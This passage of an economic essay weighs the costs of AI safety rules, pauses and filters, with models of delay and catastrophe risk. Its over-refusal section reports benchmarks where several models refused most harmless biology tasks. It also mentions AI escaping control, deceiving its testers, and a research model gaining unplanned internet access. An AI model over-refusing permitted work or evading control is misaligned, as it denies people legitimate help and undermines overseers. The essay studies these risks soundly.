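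Real losses could be larger than in this example if the excluded companies would have invented better products. They could also be smaller, because a company that leaves the market stops paying its own overheads. Less competition may also reduce catastrophic risk. In Gan's model, catastrophe was less likely with two racing labs than with three, so a rule that kept one lab out could reduce the danger regardless of its other requirements. That argument applies only to companies that would have joined the race. Most small AI companies will not, because they build products on other companies' models.

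### What happened after GDPR

The best-studied comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and covers companies of almost every size. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. Websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent in the week after the law took effect, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The drop in use and the rise in concentration had both faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were scrutinizing most closely.

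The effect on new products seems to have been larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successes. Using a model, the researchers estimate that users' long-run loss is about a third of the benefit they got from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

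These results show that a protective rule can reduce entry and, at least for a while, favour large companies. They don't show that GDPR did more harm than good, because that depends on what the extra privacy was worth. AI safety rules may also have smaller effects than GDPR, which restricted the use of personal data that many small apps depended on for income. Most AI safety rules instead require tests and documents.

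Environmental rules appear to have had milder effects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a review which found that they generally had small effects on competitiveness and somewhat encouraged cleaner technology. But a country's industry can stay competitive while its small companies lose ground to its large ones, so the review doesn't settle whether regulation keeps new companies out.

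### The cost of the AI Act and SB 53

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest product rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs would be 5 to 9 percent of the price. They apply to each system and give large companies little advantage.

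The advantage comes from the quality management system, a set of company-wide procedures that the Act also requires. A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, put the cost of setting one up from nothing at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The upper figure is 3.3 percent of annual revenue for a company with €10 million in sales and 0.03 percent for one with €1 billion. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that a small company could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40 percent of its profit. Much of the gap between the low and high estimates depends on whether a company already has such procedures. All these figures are forecasts made before the final law, which gives small companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

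California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids most of the problem through its thresholds. Its main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Developers with equally large models but less revenue have lighter duties. There are fewer estimates of compliance costs for SB 53 than for the AI Act, but the revenue threshold limits the burden. Even if the main duties cost $10 million a year, which is probably too high for a law about disclosure, that would be 2 percent of revenue for the smallest company they cover, and the $50 million company in the first example would pay none of it.

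A federal discussion draft takes a similar approach, with mandates for large frontier developers only and a three-year ban on state rules about how companies develop models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A threshold also gives companies just below it a reason to stay there. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended that California combine computing thresholds with tiered requirements and exemptions. Under tiered requirements, a growing company would take on new duties a few at a time.

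### How scrutiny of large companies can help newcomers

A rule that binds only large companies raises the leaders' costs but not those of their smaller rivals, the reverse of what Salop and Scheffman described. Public pressure can have the same effect without a law. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) starts from the observation that an established AI company risks its reputation if its model behaves badly, while few people notice a newcomer's failures. In the paper's model, each company trains on a mixture of data that improves performance and data that improves safety, and the two goals partly conflict. The established company has to give up some performance for safety. A newcomer faces less scrutiny and gives up less, so it can match the leader's performance with far less data.

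As a simplified example, suppose a model's error rate is 1/√N after training on N examples, and that meeting public expectations of safety adds 0.04. An established company with 10,000 examples has an error rate of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A newcomer that doesn't have to meet those expectations reaches 0.05 with 400 examples. Even with unlimited data, the established company would have an error rate of 0.04, which the newcomer could match with 625 examples.

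The result comes from a mathematical model of linear regression, a much simpler technique than those behind chatbots, and it disappears if both companies face the same safety requirement. The newcomer enters the market by being less safe, so some customers move to a product that causes more harm. An exemption for small companies also trades safety for competition, which is worthwhile only while the exempt companies are too small or their models too weak to do much damage.

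### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should already be slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

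The second step could break antitrust law, because competitors would agree on how fast to improve their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not intend to wait for one. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

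The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. US antitrust law generally protects lobbying, even when it is meant to hurt competitors. The law can therefore stop companies from privately agreeing to slow down, but it can do little about a company that raises its rivals' costs by persuading Congress to pass a rule.

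An effort to loosen antitrust law began before the essay appeared. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives a reason for some such change that is unrelated to slowing down. It points out that US companies are not working together to stop Chinese labs from copying their models' abilities, and proposes a targeted fix.

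Critics saw a bid for market power. The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell stock.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the most detailed case against the plan. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the leading companies a cartel. Gomez's main precedent is the credit rating industry. In 1975, US regulators gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies to grade their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three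 agencies, which went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis.

That precedent is a good warning about AI evaluators, who are scarce and often depend for access on the companies they evaluate. It supports open criteria for who may evaluate and payment that is independent of those companies. It is a weaker argument against requiring evaluations at all, since investors would still have needed someone to grade the bonds.

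Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of Palantir, objected to the political campaign around the plan. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he criticised people close to Anthropic and OpenAI for funding groups that campaign for stricter rules, and warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Lonsdale owns part of Anthropic and would presumably profit if its rivals struggled, so his objection is harder to attribute to self-interest than that of Gomez, who competes with the companies he accuses.

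The companies deny that they want to set the rules themselves. OpenAI wrote in June that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, not any single lab, company or interest group. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic has always argued for well-considered regulation, even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture, and he commits Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals do. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, the company has sometimes acted against its commercial interest, but that doesn't show how the pacing plan would affect its competitors.

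A slowdown that binds only the leaders would probably help companies like Cohere by giving them time to catch up, but customers would wait longer for better models. The common standards are a greater threat to outsiders, because companies that write standards together can choose ones they already meet. An antitrust exemption that let companies agree on the pace of development but left the standards to a public body would remove much of this danger. Milder changes could also help. Lawfare suggests that antitrust agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, or that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

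### A bill that safety advocates called too weak

In October, a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Safety advocates attacked it, which would be surprising if Anthropic wanted heavy rules to crush its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the bill would override some state laws without replacing them with a very strong federal standard. The bill would also require the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model, and Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to block the model first and argue its case afterwards.

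Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He said the draft took its risk threshold from existing California law and that Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws to leave states a larger role. The draft also left out some ideas from Amodei's essay because they were too new to put into legal language.

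The draft is evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that Anthropic seeks the heaviest rules it can get. It doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because Stigler's theory predicts rules that suit the industry, and those can be light. A modest federal law that replaces stricter state laws would save a large developer money. Mowshowitz suspected such a motive, writing that the section on blocking models looked like a choice to put business interests first. But the draft would do little to keep small companies out, since they could easily follow light rules too.

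Anthropic's position then became stricter. Amodei's November essay calls for legislation with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Those limits would bind the leading developers first, including Anthropic. A critic who treats a strict proposal as an attempt to keep out rivals and a weak one as regulatory capture can explain anything the company does, so neither reading is much evidence of its motives. It would be more useful to work out who would pay under each clause, and whether a company a tenth of Anthropic's size could comply.

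A company that asks for regulation also may not be able to control what it gets. In June, the US government used its export-control powers against one of Anthropic's own models. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes two advocates of lighter regulation, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, warning that such unexplained interventions would make every company slower to release new models.

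### Does the motive matter?

Companies can gain from weak rules as easily as from strict ones. Abiri argues that the case for deregulating AI persists partly because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability. Many AI rules attract both selfish support and selfish opposition, so neither is enough to show whether a rule is good or bad.

In the late 1980s, the chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support an international treaty to phase them out. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, so the phase-out may well have helped it against competitors that had none. The phase-out also allowed the ozone layer to start recovering. The treaty is one of the most successful environmental agreements ever made, and rejecting it because of DuPont's motive would have been a mistake.

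A company's selfish motive is a good reason to distrust what it says about the danger, the cost of compliance and the effect on its rivals, and to get those numbers from someone else. In the example of the AI assistants, the rule for all companies was harmful because it cost $650 million and prevented only $600 million of harm, which would have been true even if every company that supported it had been sincere.

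## What does it cost to delay AI for safety?

The slowdown that Amodei proposed would delay better AI for everyone. If AI eventually cures diseases, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or roughly 5 million a month.

If AI would have prevented a tenth of the roughly 5 million deaths that occur each month, a month's delay leads to about 500,000 more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the delay saves as many lives on average as it loses if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points. If AI would have prevented all the deaths, the delay has to lower that probability by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. These figures don't depend on when the benefits begin, because a month's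 delay postpones the benefits by a month whether they would have started in 2030 or 2050.

This calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given month are old. If AI saved them without slowing ageing, each would gain perhaps ten years of life, while the average person would lose about 40 in an extinction. Counting years of life instead of deaths would therefore lower the break-even figures by three-quarters. The calculation also omits the higher incomes and better health that would be postponed, which add to the harm of delay. It leaves out future generations too, who would lose everything in an extinction but very little from a month's wait.

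### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

Bostrom, a philosopher, compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People who decline superintelligence still grow old and die. This makes the choice different from Russian roulette, to which critics of AI development often compare it, because anyone who declines to play that game is safe.

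The simplest model in the paper offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

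which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised remaining life from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful model asks how long to wait while safety improves. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p and falls at a constant rate r, while people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. The best wait is

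t* = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Fast progress finishes the job soon, and slow progress makes waiting nearly useless.

The model sets m₀ at 2.5 percent a year, because a constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But the world's 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.76 percent of its population a year. Because people mostly die late in life, a constant rate that matches their life expectancy more than triples the number of deaths during a short delay. The table gives the formula's solutions at both rates.

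| Risk if launched now | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait at Bostrom's death rate | Best wait at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 1% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

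People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long. Even so, the correction lengthens the recommended waits in the middle of the table from months to about a decade. In the case with a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the recommended launch comes when the risk is still 18.6 percent under the original model, but about 6 percent with the actual death rate.

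Discounting also lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the wait increases from 8 months to 2.6 years. A better quality of life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Once the future is attractive enough, people mainly care about living to see it, and further improvements hardly change the best launch date.

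Bostrom advises developers to move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that researchers can learn most from the actual system. In the paper's more detailed model, he assumes that safety improves very rapidly for the first weeks or months after AGI exists, quickly for about another year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. The early gains could be much smaller if the AI deceived its testers.

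Pauses can also backfire. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, that a brief moratorium could become permanent, and that an early pause which seems pointless could make people less willing to pause later. The least risky pause is one that a leading developer takes while it is ahead, because it ends when a rival catches up, but leads now last only a few months.

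### Who is missing from the calculation?

Bostrom's paper drew its strongest criticism for counting only the interests of people who already exist. Critics object that these people also care about their children and humanity's future, so a calculation based only on their own life expectancy misrepresents even their interests. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one part of a larger moral view, and that governments in practice spend far more on the living than on distant generations. The paper adds that concern for grandchildren favours delay while concern for grandparents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out.

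That reply doesn't cover concern for people who are not yet born, and even a little of this concern makes the wait much longer. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the case with a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the wait then rises from 8 months to about 11 years, even at Bostrom's death rate, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6 percent to about 6.4 percent.

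Another objection to the 97 percent figure is that the simple model gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, which doesn't make a 97 percent risk acceptable, and that killing people deliberately may differ morally from letting technology proceed. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that nobody should quote 97 percent as a level of risk society ought to accept.

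Critics also point out that the benefits may not reach everyone. If only a tenth of people received the longer life and the rest kept their 40 years, the threshold in the simple model would fall from 97 to 77 percent. The model also omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which would lower the threshold further.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer delay. In the paper's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI could make sense, since most of them would live to see it. The main results assume no such breakthrough.

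If future generations count equally, a year's delay loses very little compared with the whole future, and the main reason to hurry is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that a one-year delay would reduce the risk from AI by about 1 percent and add only 0.0001 percent of natural existential risk. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, which is also small by comparison. The 1 percent figure is a guess, but even if it were a hundred times too high, delay would still reduce the total risk from these sources.

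### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), the economist Jones asks how much extinction risk society should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. He considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10 in this case. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six years of consumption, and that value rises as people get richer.

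How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should never start for either value of γ, because the ratio is only 5.

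A second version has a single risk at the moment of adoption, and the AI may also halve the death rate.

| Largest acceptable extinction risk | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because people who are already comfortable gain only so much from more consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise finds that when γ is above 1, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk however much AI speeds up growth. Longer lives can justify more risk, because the added years of life directly offset the years that people might lose. The case against delay therefore rests mainly on the medical advances AI could bring.

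With infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves the death rate alone, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate. Part of that increase comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that the population keeps growing faster when fewer people die. With a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of at most 50 percent in Jones's example, which counts the extra people alive at any time as a benefit.

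These thresholds concern whether to adopt AI at all. A society can reject AI that carries a 2 percent risk today and adopt it in five years, once the risk has fallen. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to pauses, and a 2025 correction to its code shows that pausing is sometimes optimal.

Jones's equations also apply to short delays. With γ at 2 and a small initial risk, a month's delay does the same harm as adding 0.016 percentage points of extinction risk if AI only raises growth, or 0.054 points if it also halves the death rate. Both figures fall within the range of 0.006 to 0.06 points from the simple count of deaths.

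### What does a month of delay buy?

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk each month removes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies one lab during the 18-month takeoff period from the earlier race model and distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard builds up the longer the lab stays at a given level of capability, because an AI in use has more chances to escape control. Step hazard comes from moving to a higher level, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Slowing down increases state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. During a pause, the lab adds no step hazard, but state hazard continues to build up.

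As in the race model, the safety knowledge gained during a delay can outweigh this extra exposure. Gan's value of a month is

mA − w,

where m is the rate at which research reduces later hazard, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the scenario's 75 percent corresponds to 1.386. At the start, the value of a month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117.

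The value of a month's pause falls as the lab advances and becomes negative after month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Three-quarters of the danger in this scenario comes after month 15.1, so pausing stops helping just as the situation becomes alarming. If the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7.

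These values are derived from a judgment about how well safety research works. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, thinks strict regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive the research would have to be to achieve that cut, which gives the 0.086. The next table gives the value of the first month in percentage points of catastrophe risk, for other levels of danger and for research a tenth as productive.

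| Catastrophe risk at full speed | Risk removed by the first month (percentage points) | With research a tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.9 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.007 |

If catastrophe means extinction, a month's delay does as much harm as raising the risk of catastrophe by 0.006 to 0.06 percentage points, so the first month is worth taking in most of these cases. It clearly does more harm than good only when AI would save many lives and either the danger is small or the research does little to reduce it. Delay would be less valuable than the table suggests if a catastrophe left most people alive.

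Each additional month of a pause is worth less than the one before, because less risk remains to remove. At the higher loss of 0.06 points a month and the fitted productivity, the pause should last nearly two years if the full-speed risk is 5 percent, but only three or four months if it is 1 percent. Any months beyond these lengths are overinvestment, even if the pause as a whole still saves lives.

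An early pause works best in Gan's scenario, while Bostrom prefers one near the end. Part of the disagreement is about whether early research helps with later models. When Gan assumes that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best start for a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. A pause starting then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. Neither assumption alone moves the best start by more than about two months.

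The rest of the disagreement is about what happens to the finished system during the pause. Bostrom's pause comes before wide deployment, when researchers might keep the system contained. Gan's lab keeps its current model running, so a late pause leaves a dangerous model in operation. Better containment would lower w and make a late pause more attractive. A late pause would also be more attractive if the danger continued after the takeoff period, because Gan counts danger only until that period ends.

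### Can going faster reduce the total risk?

Gan finds that if safety research achieved nothing, limiting the lab to a much smaller share of computing power for capability research would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, entirely from extra state hazard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole.

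In their first model, the yearly risk of extinction depends only on the level of technology. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2 percent a year. The total risk is about 10 percent if this takes 50 years and about 5 percent if it takes 25. Stopping partway would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk makes extinction certain if it continues forever. If later technology never becomes safe, extinction is eventually certain at any speed, so acceleration doesn't reduce the chance of survival.

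Their second reason for speed is that safety is a luxury. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk can therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

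This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a weaker one against delaying AI. The result applies when every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. During a pause in AI development, work on vaccines, computer security and safety research could continue. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of such uneven progress could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

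Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Technology increases the danger in proportion to (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while protective measures divide it by (1 + t)² however fast technology advances. If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If faster progress raises k above 1, that chance falls to zero. AI safety resembles this example to the extent that researchers need time more than they need stronger models. If they can learn only from stronger models, the argument for speed applies.

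Speed also doesn't reduce step hazard. If each new model carries a fixed risk, developing it sooner only brings the risk forward. If moving quickly makes each step more dangerous, because labs have less time to test, acceleration raises total step hazard. Computing power keeps growing while a lab pauses, so the lab can advance unusually fast afterwards. In Gan's model, this faster progress reduces state hazard so much that a 12-month pause at the start lowers risk by 4.7 percentage points even when nobody learns anything. That benefit could disappear if rapid steps were more dangerous than slow ones.

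### What would customers lose?

A regulator might promise both to cap the danger and to limit the delay. Gan sets the cap at a hazard of about 0.05 a month for three companies combined and allows each advance in capability to arrive at most 12 months late, since a foreign rival could catch up in about a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have about 57 times the permitted state hazard. Reducing the hazard to the permitted level takes 5.8 halvings, and each takes at least 2.9 months when the lab uses all its computing power for safety, so the lab needs more than 17 months.

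The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the lab could not keep both promises under any policy. If it is at least 69 percent as productive, the lab can keep both by devoting all computing power to safety research for a year and then repeating its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

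This policy leaves a catastrophe risk of 8 percent at that lower productivity. Customers get nothing for the first two and a half years, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, seven and a half months of initial learning would be enough, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent. Evidence about safety research can therefore show whether the regulator can keep the same promise, and can greatly reduce what customers lose when it does.

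The 13 percent covers only lost services, which Gan values by their quantity and quality. It leaves out people who would die because a cure came later. A year's delay could lead to up to 62 million such deaths, which on a simple count of deaths is equivalent to 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk. If AI services would be worth $10 trillion over the five years, losing 13 percent of that would be a loss of $1.3 trillion, equivalent to 130,000 deaths at $10 million a life. A regulator who looked only at services would therefore miss most of the possible harm.

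### Waiting to learn

Waiting can also be worthwhile when it does not make AI safer, because society may find out whether the danger is real. Suppose a new AI tool would bring benefits of $100 million a month for two years, but has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 billion of permanent harm. Releasing it now is worth $1.4 billion on average, which is $2.4 billion in benefits minus an expected loss of $1 billion. If three months of tests would reveal the harm, testing first and canceling the tool if it is dangerous is worth $1.89 billion on average, which is 90 percent of the remaining $2.1 billion in benefits.

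The answer changes if the harm is reversible. If the company could withdraw a dangerous tool at once, after only $1 billion of damage, releasing it immediately would be worth $2.06 billion, more than testing first. Waiting is also useless if the harm appears only when many people use the tool, because three months of laboratory testing would cost $300 million without revealing it.

Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that society may do best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs when some of the costs are hard to reverse. Joshua Gans has modelled AI adoption while society learns about harms. He notes that when regulators don't know how that learning will happen, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo find that the best worst-case guarantee comes from a speed limit that adapts to what regulators learn, which a fixed delay can't do. Bostrom's model with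 safety tests leads to a similar adaptive policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 in response to news of this kind. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader pause from September 20 to October 1, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

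The count of deaths gives an upper limit on the lives lost to the September pause. If the pause delayed AI's medical benefits worldwide by the full 11 days, and AI would eventually prevent every death, the loss of life was equivalent to raising extinction risk by about 0.02 percentage points. The real figure is probably far lower, since one company's pause need not delay its rivals' discoveries. Even at the upper limit, the pause was worthwhile if the new controls lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 4,000.

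## What do overcautious refusals cost?

Delaying a new model keeps it from everyone for a time. A company can instead release the model and have it refuse requests that look dangerous. This doesn't affect most users, but it can make the model almost unusable for a few. Refusing a harmless request is called an over-refusal. Like delays, over-refusals are a drawback of safety measures that doesn't appear in any budget.

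### How strict should a filter be?

AI companies often run a filter, usually a smaller AI system, alongside the main model. The filter scores how dangerous each request looks, and the company blocks any request that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A vaccine developer and a terrorist may ask about the same virus, so no threshold will block every dangerous request and allow every harmless one.

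Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and the filter blocks 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 0.5 percent of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous requests and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones, or about 526 for each dangerous request it stops. If each withheld answer was worth $2 to the user, the filter's benefits exceed this cost when stopping a dangerous request is worth more than about $1,050.

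The $1,050 is an average, so it doesn't show what the last few catches cost. The next table compares this filter with three other settings, whose error rates are also invented.

| Setting | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Average cost per dangerous request stopped | Cost of each extra one, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 5,000 | $125 | – |
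| Filter in the example | 95 | 50,000 | $1,050 | $6,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 200,000 | $4,040 | $75,000 |
| Refuse everything | 100 | 10 million | $200,000 | $19.6 million |

If stopping a dangerous request is worth $2,000, the filter in the example does more good than harm. But the lenient setting would be better, because the last 15 dangerous requests cost $6,000 each to stop.

The right setting depends on the harm at stake. Suppose one in a million dangerous requests would, if answered, lead to a pandemic that killed a million people. At $10 million a life, stopping a dangerous request is worth $10 million on average, and the strict setting is the best of the four. If the filter instead stops insults, and avoiding one is worth $50, even the lenient setting blocks too much. A company that used one threshold for every topic would be too strict about insults, too lenient about pandemics, or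 both.

### Three biology benchmarks

Over-refusal is easiest to study in biology, where the same knowledge can help make medicines and weapons. Three research teams published benchmarks in 2026 that test AI models on both harmless and risky biology requests.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions, with the target being an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. Each model received all 141 prompts five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6. Three models, Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused more than half the time when the target was an ordinary human protein.

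*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which use tools to work through multi-step tasks. Fourteen experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom. They also invented 46 tasks whose hazard an agent could find only by analysing the attached data. The team tested 16 configurations, each a model paired with the software that operates it. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones, and nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

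Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model began reasoning. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40 percent of routine tasks, while the model declined 4 percent. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to alarming words rather than to the underlying biology.

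The comparison is deliberately difficult for such filters, because the routine tasks are full of alarming words and the hazardous ones don't contain them. Many dangerous requests may be more obvious in real traffic. The team also doesn't consider the routine tasks perfectly safe, so a cautious company could reasonably refuse some of them.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on direct questions, asking each question ten times. Fifteen experts and their reviewers agreed that a model should refuse to answer 398 risky questions for the general public and should answer 144 harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions, but many also answered most of the risky ones.

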